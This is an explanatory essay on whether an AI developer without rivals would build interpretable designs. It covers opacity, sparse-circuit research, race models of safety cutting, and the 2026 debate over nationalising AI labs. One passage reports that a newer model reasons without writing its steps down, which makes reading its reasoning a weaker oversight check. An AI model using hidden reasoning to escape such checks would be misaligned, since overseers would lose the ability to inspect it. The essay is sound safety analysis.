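# Would an AI project without competitors choose interpretable designs?

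## What the question asks

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following steps a programmer wrote. The companies that train them can measure what they do and print out every number inside them, but cannot fully explain how those numbers produce an answer. This makes them opaque designs. An interpretable design is one built so that people can see and check how the system reaches its outputs. Researchers have proposed several, but no leading company builds its main products on one.

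A common explanation for opaque AI is competition. Companies in a race keep whatever improves fastest, because customers and investors go to the leader. Large neural networks improved fastest, so companies settled on them even though they are opaque. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), a study of how middle powers deal with AI, similarly attributes opacity to incentives that put speed, scale and competitive advantage ahead of interpretability. If this is right, it seems that a developer without rivals could choose a slower design that people can inspect.

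A project without competitors could choose interpretable designs, but that doesn't mean it would. That conclusion holds only if a usable interpretable design exists, the pressure for speed came from the market and would end without competition, and the people in charge want interpretability enough to accept its drawbacks. Tran's own account complicates the conclusion because it includes two causes of opacity besides commerce, and a monopoly would remove neither. One is mathematical complexity, since a network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers is hard to follow whoever owns it. The other is the rivalry between the United States and China, which leads governments to treat disclosure as a security risk. Tran's main commercial example is Tesla, which faces competition and chose opaque networks for its self-driving software over modular or rule-based alternatives. However, there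 is no carmaker without competitors to compare it with.

### Neural networks, scaling and opacity

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Software turns text into numbers and feeds them to a first layer of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a "weight", adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function f to the sum. Its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ), where the x's are the inputs and the w's are the weights. The next layer does the same to these outputs with its own weights, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next word.

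Training sets the weights. The developer starts them at random, has the network guess the next word of a text, measures how wrong the guess was, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. This is repeated over an enormous quantity of text. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that people design the rules of training but not the resulting behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei repeats a comparison made by Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, that developers grow these systems more than they build them.

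Scaling means making the network larger and training it on more text with more computing power. This has improved performance fairly reliably for years, and companies have invested accordingly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says major companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data-centre investments. It also describes the spread of a newer kind of scaling, which gives a trained model more computation while it works on an answer. A developer can do all of this without understanding what is inside the network. The argument from competition relies on this, because a team that stopped to work out what its network was doing would spend months on work its rivals could skip.

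Looking inside a network after training is difficult because its numbers are not organised by meaning. Amodei describes the main obstacle as "superposition". A network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Anthropic's researchers partly untangled one medium-sized commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, with a technique that searches for combinations of neurons that stand for a single idea. They found more than 30 million such "features", including one for music that expresses discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, in which case the researchers had found about 3 per cent at best.

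Secrecy is a different problem, though the term "black box" is used for it too. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work The Next Web (2020) described, distinguishes systems too complicated for anyone to follow from systems whose owners keep them private. A new owner could quickly end the secrecy but not the complexity, since even full access to the weights may not reveal why a model gave a particular output, as Tran concedes. Some of Tran's evidence, such as the five to twelve months by which open models trail proprietary ones, concerns only secrecy and has little bearing on whether competition made networks uninterpretable.

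### Four properties that share a name

People use at least four different criteria for calling a system "interpretable" or "safe by design", and a system can meet one while failing the rest.

Post-hoc interpretability is the attempt to explain an opaque model after training it. Amodei gives the example of a model answering the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers could see a feature for Dallas activate a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" activated Austin. So the model had gone through the intermediate step of identifying Texas, and had not merely memorised a pairing of Dallas with Austin. But this is only one of the millions of pathways that Amodei expects a model to contain.

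Researchers disagree about how far such explanations can go. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire argued that much of the apparent opacity comes from bad tools and a failure of imagination. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* recounts his case. One image-recognition neuron had seemed arbitrary because it responded both to foxes' faces and to the fronts of cars, but Cammarata reinterpreted it as a detector of pointy objects. In 2023 he had managed to interpret 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools on a random sample of 500, he now estimates that about 70 per cent have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that making sense of a neuron falls far short of guaranteeing a complete picture, since the same neuron might do something quite different in combination with others. GPT-2 XL is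 also tiny by present standards. If Cammarata's approach does work on the largest models, the choice between opaque and interpretable designs will matter less, because the opaque ones would become readable too.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it could measure its progress (Smith and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team has made a similar move, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey's reasons have more to do with urgency than with despair. One is that the easiest way to check a model, reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, is becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

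A second route is to design the system to be readable. OpenAI trained small language models while forcing the vast majority of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers could trace the entire mechanism. Two neurons detect the opening quotation mark and its kind, and a later step copies that kind to the end of the string. The circuit still worked when the researchers deleted the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. This is a stronger test of an explanation than most work that interprets models after training can offer. However, the researchers tested the circuit on examples and did not prove that it is right for every possible string, and large parts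 of the same models remain unexplained. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a summary from the team, describes such models as extremely expensive to train and deploy.

A third approach is to check an AI's output by proof and leave its internals as they are. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, so people can accept the result without understanding or trusting Claude. The first version was 17.4 million lines, too long for anyone to read, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter on AI. The proof gives assurance only about that theorem, not about anything else Claude does. Guaranteed-safe AI aims for the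 same assurance about safety, which would require someone to state the safety requirement as exactly as mathematicians had stated the hypothesis.

Finally, a system may have no goals. A neural network that forecasts tomorrow's temperature does nothing to bring that temperature about, so it is not an agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Its weights are still as hard to read as a chatbot's. An old hand-written chess program, by contrast, can be read line by line, but it chooses its moves in order to win. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed Scientist AI, a far more capable predictor without goals. A project that built it would have addressed a concern about AI systems' goals, but might still be unable to read the network.

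### Three kinds of project without market rivals

A non-competing project is one with no market rivals. It can still have many other rivals, and which ones it has depends on who runs it.

A commercial monopoly is a single company that no other seller can threaten. None exists in AI today. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, Mathur cites Amodei's estimate that a few months often separate the leading American companies and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. An American company could outlast or absorb its domestic competitors and still face Chinese developers and possible newcomers. Its research teams would also still compete with one another for chips and staff.

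A state project is a programme directed by one government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three ways the US government could set one up: nationalise the existing developers, start a separate government project, or form a public-private partnership. To succeed, the project would probably have to absorb friendly projects and block the others, which would eliminate its market rivals. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the government could take direct control without literally nationalising any developer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work. The foreign rival would remain, and may well be the reason the project exists. Ministries, armed services and national laboratories would also have their own claims on the project.

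For such a project, the size of its lead over other countries may matter more than the absence of a market. Amodei argues that a lead of one or two years would let democracies use part of that time for interpretability, whereas if the United States and China reached powerful AI together, any slowdown would be "essentially impossible". He wrote this in support of export controls on chips, a policy he has long favoured. Mathur reports that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, has since put off training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security, which shows that a small lead allows at least a small delay. Six weeks is enough for repairs, but replacing the system's basic design would take far longer.

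An international project has several governments in charge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a partnership of companies and allied governments under American leadership, partly because other states might respond to a purely national project by racing and cutting corners on safety. That partnership would still exclude China. A project would have no foreign rivals only if it included every state able to build advanced AI, and even then a member might cheat. The member governments would also be rivals within the project, since each would have an interest in where the money and machines go.

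The claim has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version concerns projects that no longer have market rivals but still have rivals of other kinds, which describes most of the realistic cases. The stronger version concerns a project with no serious rival anywhere, and only a nearly universal international project could fit that description.

### The nationalisation debate of 2026

Until recently, a government AI project was discussed mostly in think-tank papers. On 28 February 2026, OpenAI head Sam Altman said while answering questions from the public on X that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project". He said he had thought so for a long time, but that it did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. Futurism reported the remark in March alongside a blunter warning from Alex Karp of the software company Palantir, who told Silicon Valley that it would bring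 nationalisation on itself if it destroyed office jobs and also refused to help the military.

The immediate prompt was a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just struck its own deal with the Pentagon, which Altman admitted was rushed. Days earlier, the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept government contracts for critical goods. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* repeats a description of that threat as "soft nationalization".

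In June the argument moved to ownership when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The government would get voting rights, board seats and the power to block decisions. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) sets out these terms in order to attack them. Within days, President Trump said the government might take stakes too (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). By July, Kalash (2026) was arguing in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation had already begun, through equity stakes, subsidies and public computing power. He wanted the state's holdings kept passive, with no special power to direct model outputs.

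None of these share schemes would create a project without competitors. A government that owned half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would own two companies that still competed with each other, and a passive shareholder would have no say in how either built its models. Outright seizure comes closer. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without compensation. He treats seizure as a question of sovereignty, of who should hold a dangerous technology.

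The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders come closest to saying that a change of owner would change what gets built. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they propose turning the two companies into public laboratories if investors abandon them. Scientific cooperation would then replace competing training runs, and the public could limit the computing power used for training according to its costs and benefits. Schneier and Sanders also expect the models to become "open, transparent and responsive". Opening the laboratories would address the secrecy that Rudin described, but it would not make the weights easier to read, and the plan includes no change to the kind of system the laboratories would train.

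## How rivalry changes the choice of design

Even an interpretable design that worked would probably be ready later than an opaque one, because developers have spent years improving opaque systems. A project would accept the delay only if it thought the extra safety justified it. Rivals make waiting riskier, since one of them may win in the meantime. A project without competitors would avoid that risk but still face the other disadvantages of waiting.

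### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a project can finish an opaque design now or an interpretable one d years later. Let success with the opaque design be worth 1 (the "prize"), and let a catastrophe or a lost race be worth 0. The project picks the interpretable design when

c·e^(−rd)·(1−q)·(1−p_I) − k > 1 − p_O

The right-hand side is the value of the opaque design, where p_O is the project's estimate of the chance that this design causes a catastrophe. On the left, p_I is the same estimate for the interpretable design, and c is how useful that design is compared with the opaque one. The project's impatience, r, is the rate at which the prize loses value to it per year of waiting, and q is the chance that a rival takes the prize during the delay. The last term, k, is what the project gives up in equipment, skills and time by leaving the paradigm it started with. A paradigm is the shared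 methods, hardware, skills and measures of success that a field uses to build its systems. The inequality is an illustration, not a published result, and the numbers that follow are also invented.

Suppose the project puts the risk at 10 per cent for the opaque design and 2 per cent for the interpretable one, the two are equally useful (c = 1), and switching is free (k = 0). If the project has no rivals and r is 5 per cent a year, it will accept a delay of up to 1.7 years. If r is 20 per cent, it will accept a delay of up to about 5 months.

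If the interpretable design were less useful or costly to switch to, the project would accept only a shorter delay. Even with no delay, it would reject an interpretable design that was less than about 92 per cent as useful as the opaque one, or that cost more than 8 per cent of the prize to switch to. These limits would be hard to meet with designs as expensive as OpenAI's sparse models.

If the project has a rival, the delay is one year and r is 5 per cent, a 3.5 per cent chance of losing the prize is enough to make the project choose the opaque design. Competition is an attractive explanation of opacity because even a patient developer that thinks the opaque design is five times as dangerous will choose it to avoid a small chance of losing.

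Rivalry has the same effect in this model as impatience. If the chance of losing builds up at a steady rate of h per year, then 1−q equals e^(−hd), and h adds to r. A project with r = 5 per cent and h = 15 per cent will wait 5 months, exactly as long as a project with no rivals and r = 20 per cent. Removing the rivals eliminates h but leaves the project's other reasons to hurry.

The project's beliefs about danger matter at least as much. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent for the opaque design and 1 per cent for the interpretable one, it will wait only 2.4 months at r = 5 per cent, even though the interpretable design halves the risk. But a catastrophe may be much worse than getting nothing. If the project counts it as a loss of ten prizes, the opaque design is worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the interpretable one is worth 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78 before discounting. Discounting shrinks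 the 0.78 but never makes it negative, so the interpretable design remains the better choice however long the delay. A project that answers to everyone who would suffer the catastrophe has more reason to count it this way than a company that counts only its own losses.

### Why rivals cut safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster, and every team gets a payoff of 0.

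A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 minus its "enmity". Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. By giving up a little safety, a team slightly improves its chance of winning, which matters more to it the greater its enmity. In return it runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, that is one case in n, so the more teams there are, the less this deters each of them. The teams stop cutting where the gain and the loss balance, which is at

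safety = μ / (n × enmity)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams push it up to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams and brings it down to 60 per cent for five.

If the two teams in this example can see each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, so it takes no risk if the lead is large enough and a great deal if the second team is close behind. More teams generally mean more risk in this model, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others than against one.

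Sharing the prize reduces the pressure without reducing the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by the winner to give away part of its profits. If half the prize goes to causes that every team values as highly as its own profits, the effective enmity falls by half. Governments might lower the stakes between them in the same way by agreeing to split the proceeds of a joint project.

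Armstrong and colleagues do not work out the case of a single team, but the payoffs imply that it would choose full safety, because it wins at any score. This seems to support the idea that a non-competing project would pick the safer design, but the result follows easily because safety's only drawback in the model is a lower chance of winning the race. In the inequality, this means r and k are 0 and c is 1. With those values, a lone project would pick the safer design no matter how small the difference or how long the wait.

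Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe other burdens that safety places on developers. Testing and research into a system's effects take time and money. Safety can also reduce performance, as when developers limit the speed of a self-driving car, and it can mean giving up a lucrative product. A monopoly would face all of these burdens, but it would have less reason to sacrifice safety to develop faster. Askell and colleagues note that a front-runner also has less reason to do so as its lead grows.

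### How much of the hurry comes from competition

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a model that does count waiting as a loss. It follows AI companies ("labs") from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The main inputs come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for regulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Those inputs, which are the group's judgements rather than measurements, are three labs, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed, and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe over that period.

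Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Going slower reduces the danger because knowledge about safety has longer to build up before each stronger model arrives. A lab accepts another month of delay if that month reduces the hazard by enough, and Gan calls the minimum reduction it requires its "hurdle".

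For a single decision-maker who sets one pace for the whole industry, the hurdle is 0.25 per cent a month, which reflects impatience alone. Three labs that decide separately would have a hurdle of 0.75 per cent even if speed won them nothing. The reason is the hazard externality, the part of the risk created by a developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so a month of delay has to remove three times as much before the lab finds it worthwhile. The contest for commercial leadership adds another 7.5 points, which brings the hurdle to about 8.3 per cent. Gan's results for several arrangements show how much these hurdles matter:

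| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A common rule therefore lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk drops from 75 to 12 per cent, so the contest seems to account for 91 per cent of the reduction. But if Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds, the risk drops to 33 per cent with the contest still in place, and the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that ignores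 two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize.

The contest also explains less when the danger is smaller. With a full-speed risk of 25 per cent, the contest's share is 69 per cent if Gan removes it first and 20 per cent if he removes it second. The average is 44 per cent, which makes the hazard externality the larger cause.

These percentages are weaker evidence about real companies than they look. Gan chose the strength of speed's effect on a lab's chance of commercial leadership, rather than measuring it, so that the labs in the model would use 50 per cent of their computing power on capability. If the effect were half as strong, they would use 8 per cent and the risk would be 49 per cent. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, the labs would use more than half even without a commercial contest. Gan mentions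 surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 5 to 10 per cent. These estimates are not for development at full speed, which should be riskier, but someone who accepted them for that case would not need commercial competition to explain the race.

For a single lab, Gan's formula gives a hurdle of 0.25 per cent a month, the same as for the common rule, so a monopoly would take 69 months and run a 6 per cent risk of catastrophe. But this depends on Gan's assumption that labs discount the future at only 3 per cent a year. A single lab that discounted at 20 per cent would have a hurdle of about 1.7 per cent a month, and in this model would run a catastrophe risk of between 12 and 33 per cent. The result also depends on the danger being large, because the hazard that a month's delay removes shrinks in proportion to the overall hazard. If the risk at full speed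 were below roughly 4 per cent, a month's delay would remove too little hazard to clear even the single lab's low hurdle, and a monopoly would go as fast as the racing labs or faster.

A monopoly also has no reason to count harm to the public. In Gan's model, the only loss a lab counts from a catastrophe is its own stake. Merging the labs removes the part of the hazard externality that falls on other labs, but not the part that falls on people outside the industry. Society might therefore want an even slower pace, or a safer design, than the monopoly would choose.

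Foreign rivals limit how much a merger can reduce the risk. If a common rule can delay development by at most 12 months, the risk falls only to 47 per cent. The AI Futures Project thinks a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's labs stopped, as Gan explains in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). So in this model, a state project that absorbed every domestic lab but had a foreign competitor a year behind would face a risk much closer to that of the race than to that of the monopoly.

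Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promise internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee it all. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

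In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab remains free to set its own pace and gains as much from speed as before. Audits could still lead labs to do more safety research. If they raised safety research's share of computing power from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, but labs would respond to the lower danger by racing harder and put all their remaining computing power into capability. The same safety share under a common rule would bring the risk down to 4 per cent. If one lab promised to go slower, its two rivals would slow down only part of the way, and the risk would still be 57 per cent. The accord does not restrict the choice of design either, since its controls and audits apply to whatever kind of system a company builds.

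### When danger slows a race

In Gan's model, each lab picks one pace and sticks to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time, and find that rivals sometimes hold back voluntarily. Safety improves at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's AI improves.

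Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below (1−g)(α−β), both firms race. If it is above (1−g)α, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that start level with each other and with safety can move forward only as fast as safety does. Between the two values, either outcome is possible. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the firms race below a hazard of 0.5 and hold back above 1.

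Rivalry does its damage in the middle range of hazards, where both firms would be better off holding back but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to keep going. A merger would solve this, but it would change much less at higher or lower hazards. At high hazards, the firms already have reason to hold back. At low hazards, racing is more profitable even for two firms acting together, so a merged firm with the same joint profits would race too. This agrees with the simple inequality, in which a project that puts the risk from opaque systems at 2 per cent will wait very little even without rivals.

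Secrecy makes restraint harder to keep up. If a firm can hide its newest models for a time, it can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In part of the middle range, restraint lasts only if the hidden period is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where a project would struggle to see what the other side had built.

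Other work suggests that danger does little to slow a race. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe hurts every competitor alike, so it does not affect the comparison between moving first and moving second, and the fear of being overtaken determines the choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices varied with their position in the race, not with the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. A two-person game differs greatly from a decision by a company's board or a government, but if the finding carries over, removing rivals would change behaviour even where warnings about danger had not.

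A developer may even race to build AGI when it expects the outcome to be bad. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more goes to speed and less to safety. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In an account from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

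In the earlier example with a loss of ten prizes, suppose a rival would use the opaque design, with its 10 per cent risk, and a catastrophe would hit the waiting project too. With a one-year delay and r = 5 per cent, the project would wait only if the rival's chance of finishing first were below about 48 per cent. If the rival were certain to go ahead, waiting would be worth −1 and racing −0.1, so the project would race. Without the rival, it would never choose the opaque design. The case for removing rivals is therefore strongest when developers agree that the danger is great and none can stop the others.

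Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a government project that puts safety ahead of speed, partly because private firms might become more careful in response. But caution is part of their proposal, and the model does not show that a government would put safety first.

### From a slower project to a different design

These models support the claim that rivalry makes developers hurry and take risks, at least when the danger is substantial. They do not show that a project without rivals would build a different kind of system, because none of them includes that choice. In each model the technology stays the same and developers adjust only how they pursue it: teams set a level of safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model, labs set a share of computing power in Gan's, firms set a speed in Fudenberg and Koh's, and firms split their resources in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues'.

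*To regulate or not* (2019) comes closest to modelling a choice between designs. Each developer is either SAFE or UNSAFE. A safe developer spends resources on precautions and needs W rounds of work to reach the goal, while an unsafe one moves s times as fast and needs only W/s. These options differ from interpretable and opaque designs because both lead to the same AI in the end, whereas an interpretable design might never become as capable as an opaque one, however long the project waited. A developer might also have to retrain its staff or replace its machines to change paradigm, but it can take more precautions without doing either.

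Armstrong and colleagues briefly note that how much a team gains by cutting safety depends largely on the technology, and that the best hope may be to direct research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. An interpretable design might be such an approach. In their model, however, every team works with the same technology. Someone outside the race would have to steer research towards a better one, and ending the race would not do that by itself.

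The bigger difficulty is that a project without rivals can also use its extra time to make the opaque design safer. The inequality has so far compared an interpretable system later with an opaque one now, but the project could also keep the opaque system and spend longer testing it and applying post-hoc interpretability. Suppose six months of this work would cut the opaque system's risk from 10 to 4 per cent. At r = 5 per cent, the longest delay the project would accept for the interpretable design then falls from about 20 months to 11.

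Gan's companion paper describes how a patient opaque project might proceed. It first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops more capable models along the same path as before, but later. Because computing power keeps growing in the meantime, the project can repeat that path with a smaller share and use the rest for safety. In one version, a year's delay reduces the risk to 8 per cent, from 75 per cent at full speed. The plan works only if safety knowledge carries over to later models and the project can repeat the path it already knows. Both conditions are more plausible for a project that stays with its paradigm. A new paradigm would make some of that knowledge obsolete, and nobody could say in advance how long its path would be.

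A lone project might still switch. In Gan's model, the common rule adds 51 months to an 18-month race, and a developer that can wait more than four years has time to try a new design. Whether it would want to depends on how much safer those years make the old one. If they reduce the risk of the opaque system from 75 to 6 per cent, as Gan calculates, an interpretable design can remove at most another six percentage points, and that reduction has to justify the delay and effort of switching. But Gan's result depends on developers continuing to learn something useful from safety research. If they learned nothing, then in the model labs would not slow down either in a race or under a common rule, since delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems. In that case, an interpretable design would be the main reason to wait. So a project without rivals has a strong reason to switch only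 if it believes that the opaque system is very dangerous and that more time spent studying it will not help enough.

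## What interpretable language models cost today

In late 2026, a project that wanted an interpretable language model could add a layer of named concepts to an ordinary network. This takes little extra computing power but explains only the last step before each word. The project could also train a network with so few connections that people can trace some of its mechanisms from beginning to end, but this takes hundreds of times as much computing power. Nobody has yet built a capable model that people can read throughout and that needs little extra computing power.

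### Sparse networks with traceable circuits

OpenAI made a simple change to ordinary training to produce its sparse models, in which researchers traced how the network closes a quotation mark. After every training step, the software keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It starts with all the weights and removes more of them over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains. This leaves little room for superposition, because a neuron with few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many others.

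In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues looked for the parts of their sparse model that do particular jobs. They wrote 20 small tasks in Python code, each a choice between two ways to continue a line. For each task, a "pruning" program searched for the smallest set of parts, called a circuit, that could still do the task to a fixed standard. Pruning freezes everything outside the circuit at its average value, so it no longer responds to the text. They repeated the search on a dense model, an ordinary network with almost no zero weights, that predicted code equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

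Circuits this small let people predict how the model will fail. One circuit determines whether a list in Python code needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Longer text dilutes the average, so the researchers expected the model to close a long nested list with only one bracket. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Each of the three circuits the team studied closely took roughly a day of a researcher's time.

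Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Better training methods could reduce this, but Gao and colleagues do not expect the gap to close. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra space for wiring. The team has also struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, but enlarging the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same made it both more capable and easier to interpret.

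The team considers it infeasible to build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) this way. The goal in Gao's summary of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* is instead a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, built for study rather than as a product. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside, which the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

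A project without rivals could in theory wait until it had enough computing power. If, for illustration, its computing power quadrupled every year, it would have 100 times as much after 3.3 years and 1,000 times as much after 5. The patient lone project in the previous section's example would wait at most 1.7 years. Only a project that considered a catastrophe far worse than failure would wait longer, and it would be betting that the circuits stay readable in networks thousands of times larger.

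### Whether the explanations are right

It would also have to trust the circuits. Drori (2026, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*) trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then gave the pruning program a nonsense task. After an opening such as "when rita went to the woods", the correct next word was "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. A model would not be expected to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. So pruning can create a mechanism by deleting parts of a model, as well as uncover one that was already there.

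Another of Drori's tasks was to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During pruning, every sentence had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. The full model did not depend on this shortcut, since it was still right 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender. But many of the pruned circuits did, and got those sentences wrong. Someone who studied only one of those circuits would have had a clear but wrong explanation of how the full model chooses the pronoun.

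Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. The experiment also set deleted parts to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. One commenter suggests a tougher test in which an adversary tries to break the circuit by switching some of the deleted parts back on. OpenAI's team ran its own deletion tests but concedes that its circuits do not meet the strictest standards of faithfulness.

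Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examine one weight at a time instead of pruning. They remove the weight, record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule that describes those places. Removing one weight in OpenAI's model, for example, changes predictions at the Python keywords "import" and "from". A rule passes if keeping the weight only where the rule applies preserves at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect, and keeping it only everywhere else preserves at most 25 per cent. A rule that covers more than half of the text fails automatically, because a vague enough rule would fit any weight.

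According to the abstract, 12 to 31 per cent of weights have a short, reliable description, but the share depends heavily on how strict the test is. In OpenAI's sparse model, 35 per cent of the nonzero weights passed on a fresh sample of text, but only 15 per cent passed dependably over ten samples. For Drori's sparse model, the figures were 17 and 9.6 per cent. In two dense models, only 1.5 and 0.4 per cent passed the stricter test, so sparse training clearly helps. The shares also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules.

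These figures may be too low, because the rules consider only a few neighbouring words and cannot express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". They may also overstate how well the models are understood, because a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. On the stricter test, about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the best model have no dependable rule. A project that paid 100 times the usual price would still have a mostly unexplained model.

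### A layer of named concepts

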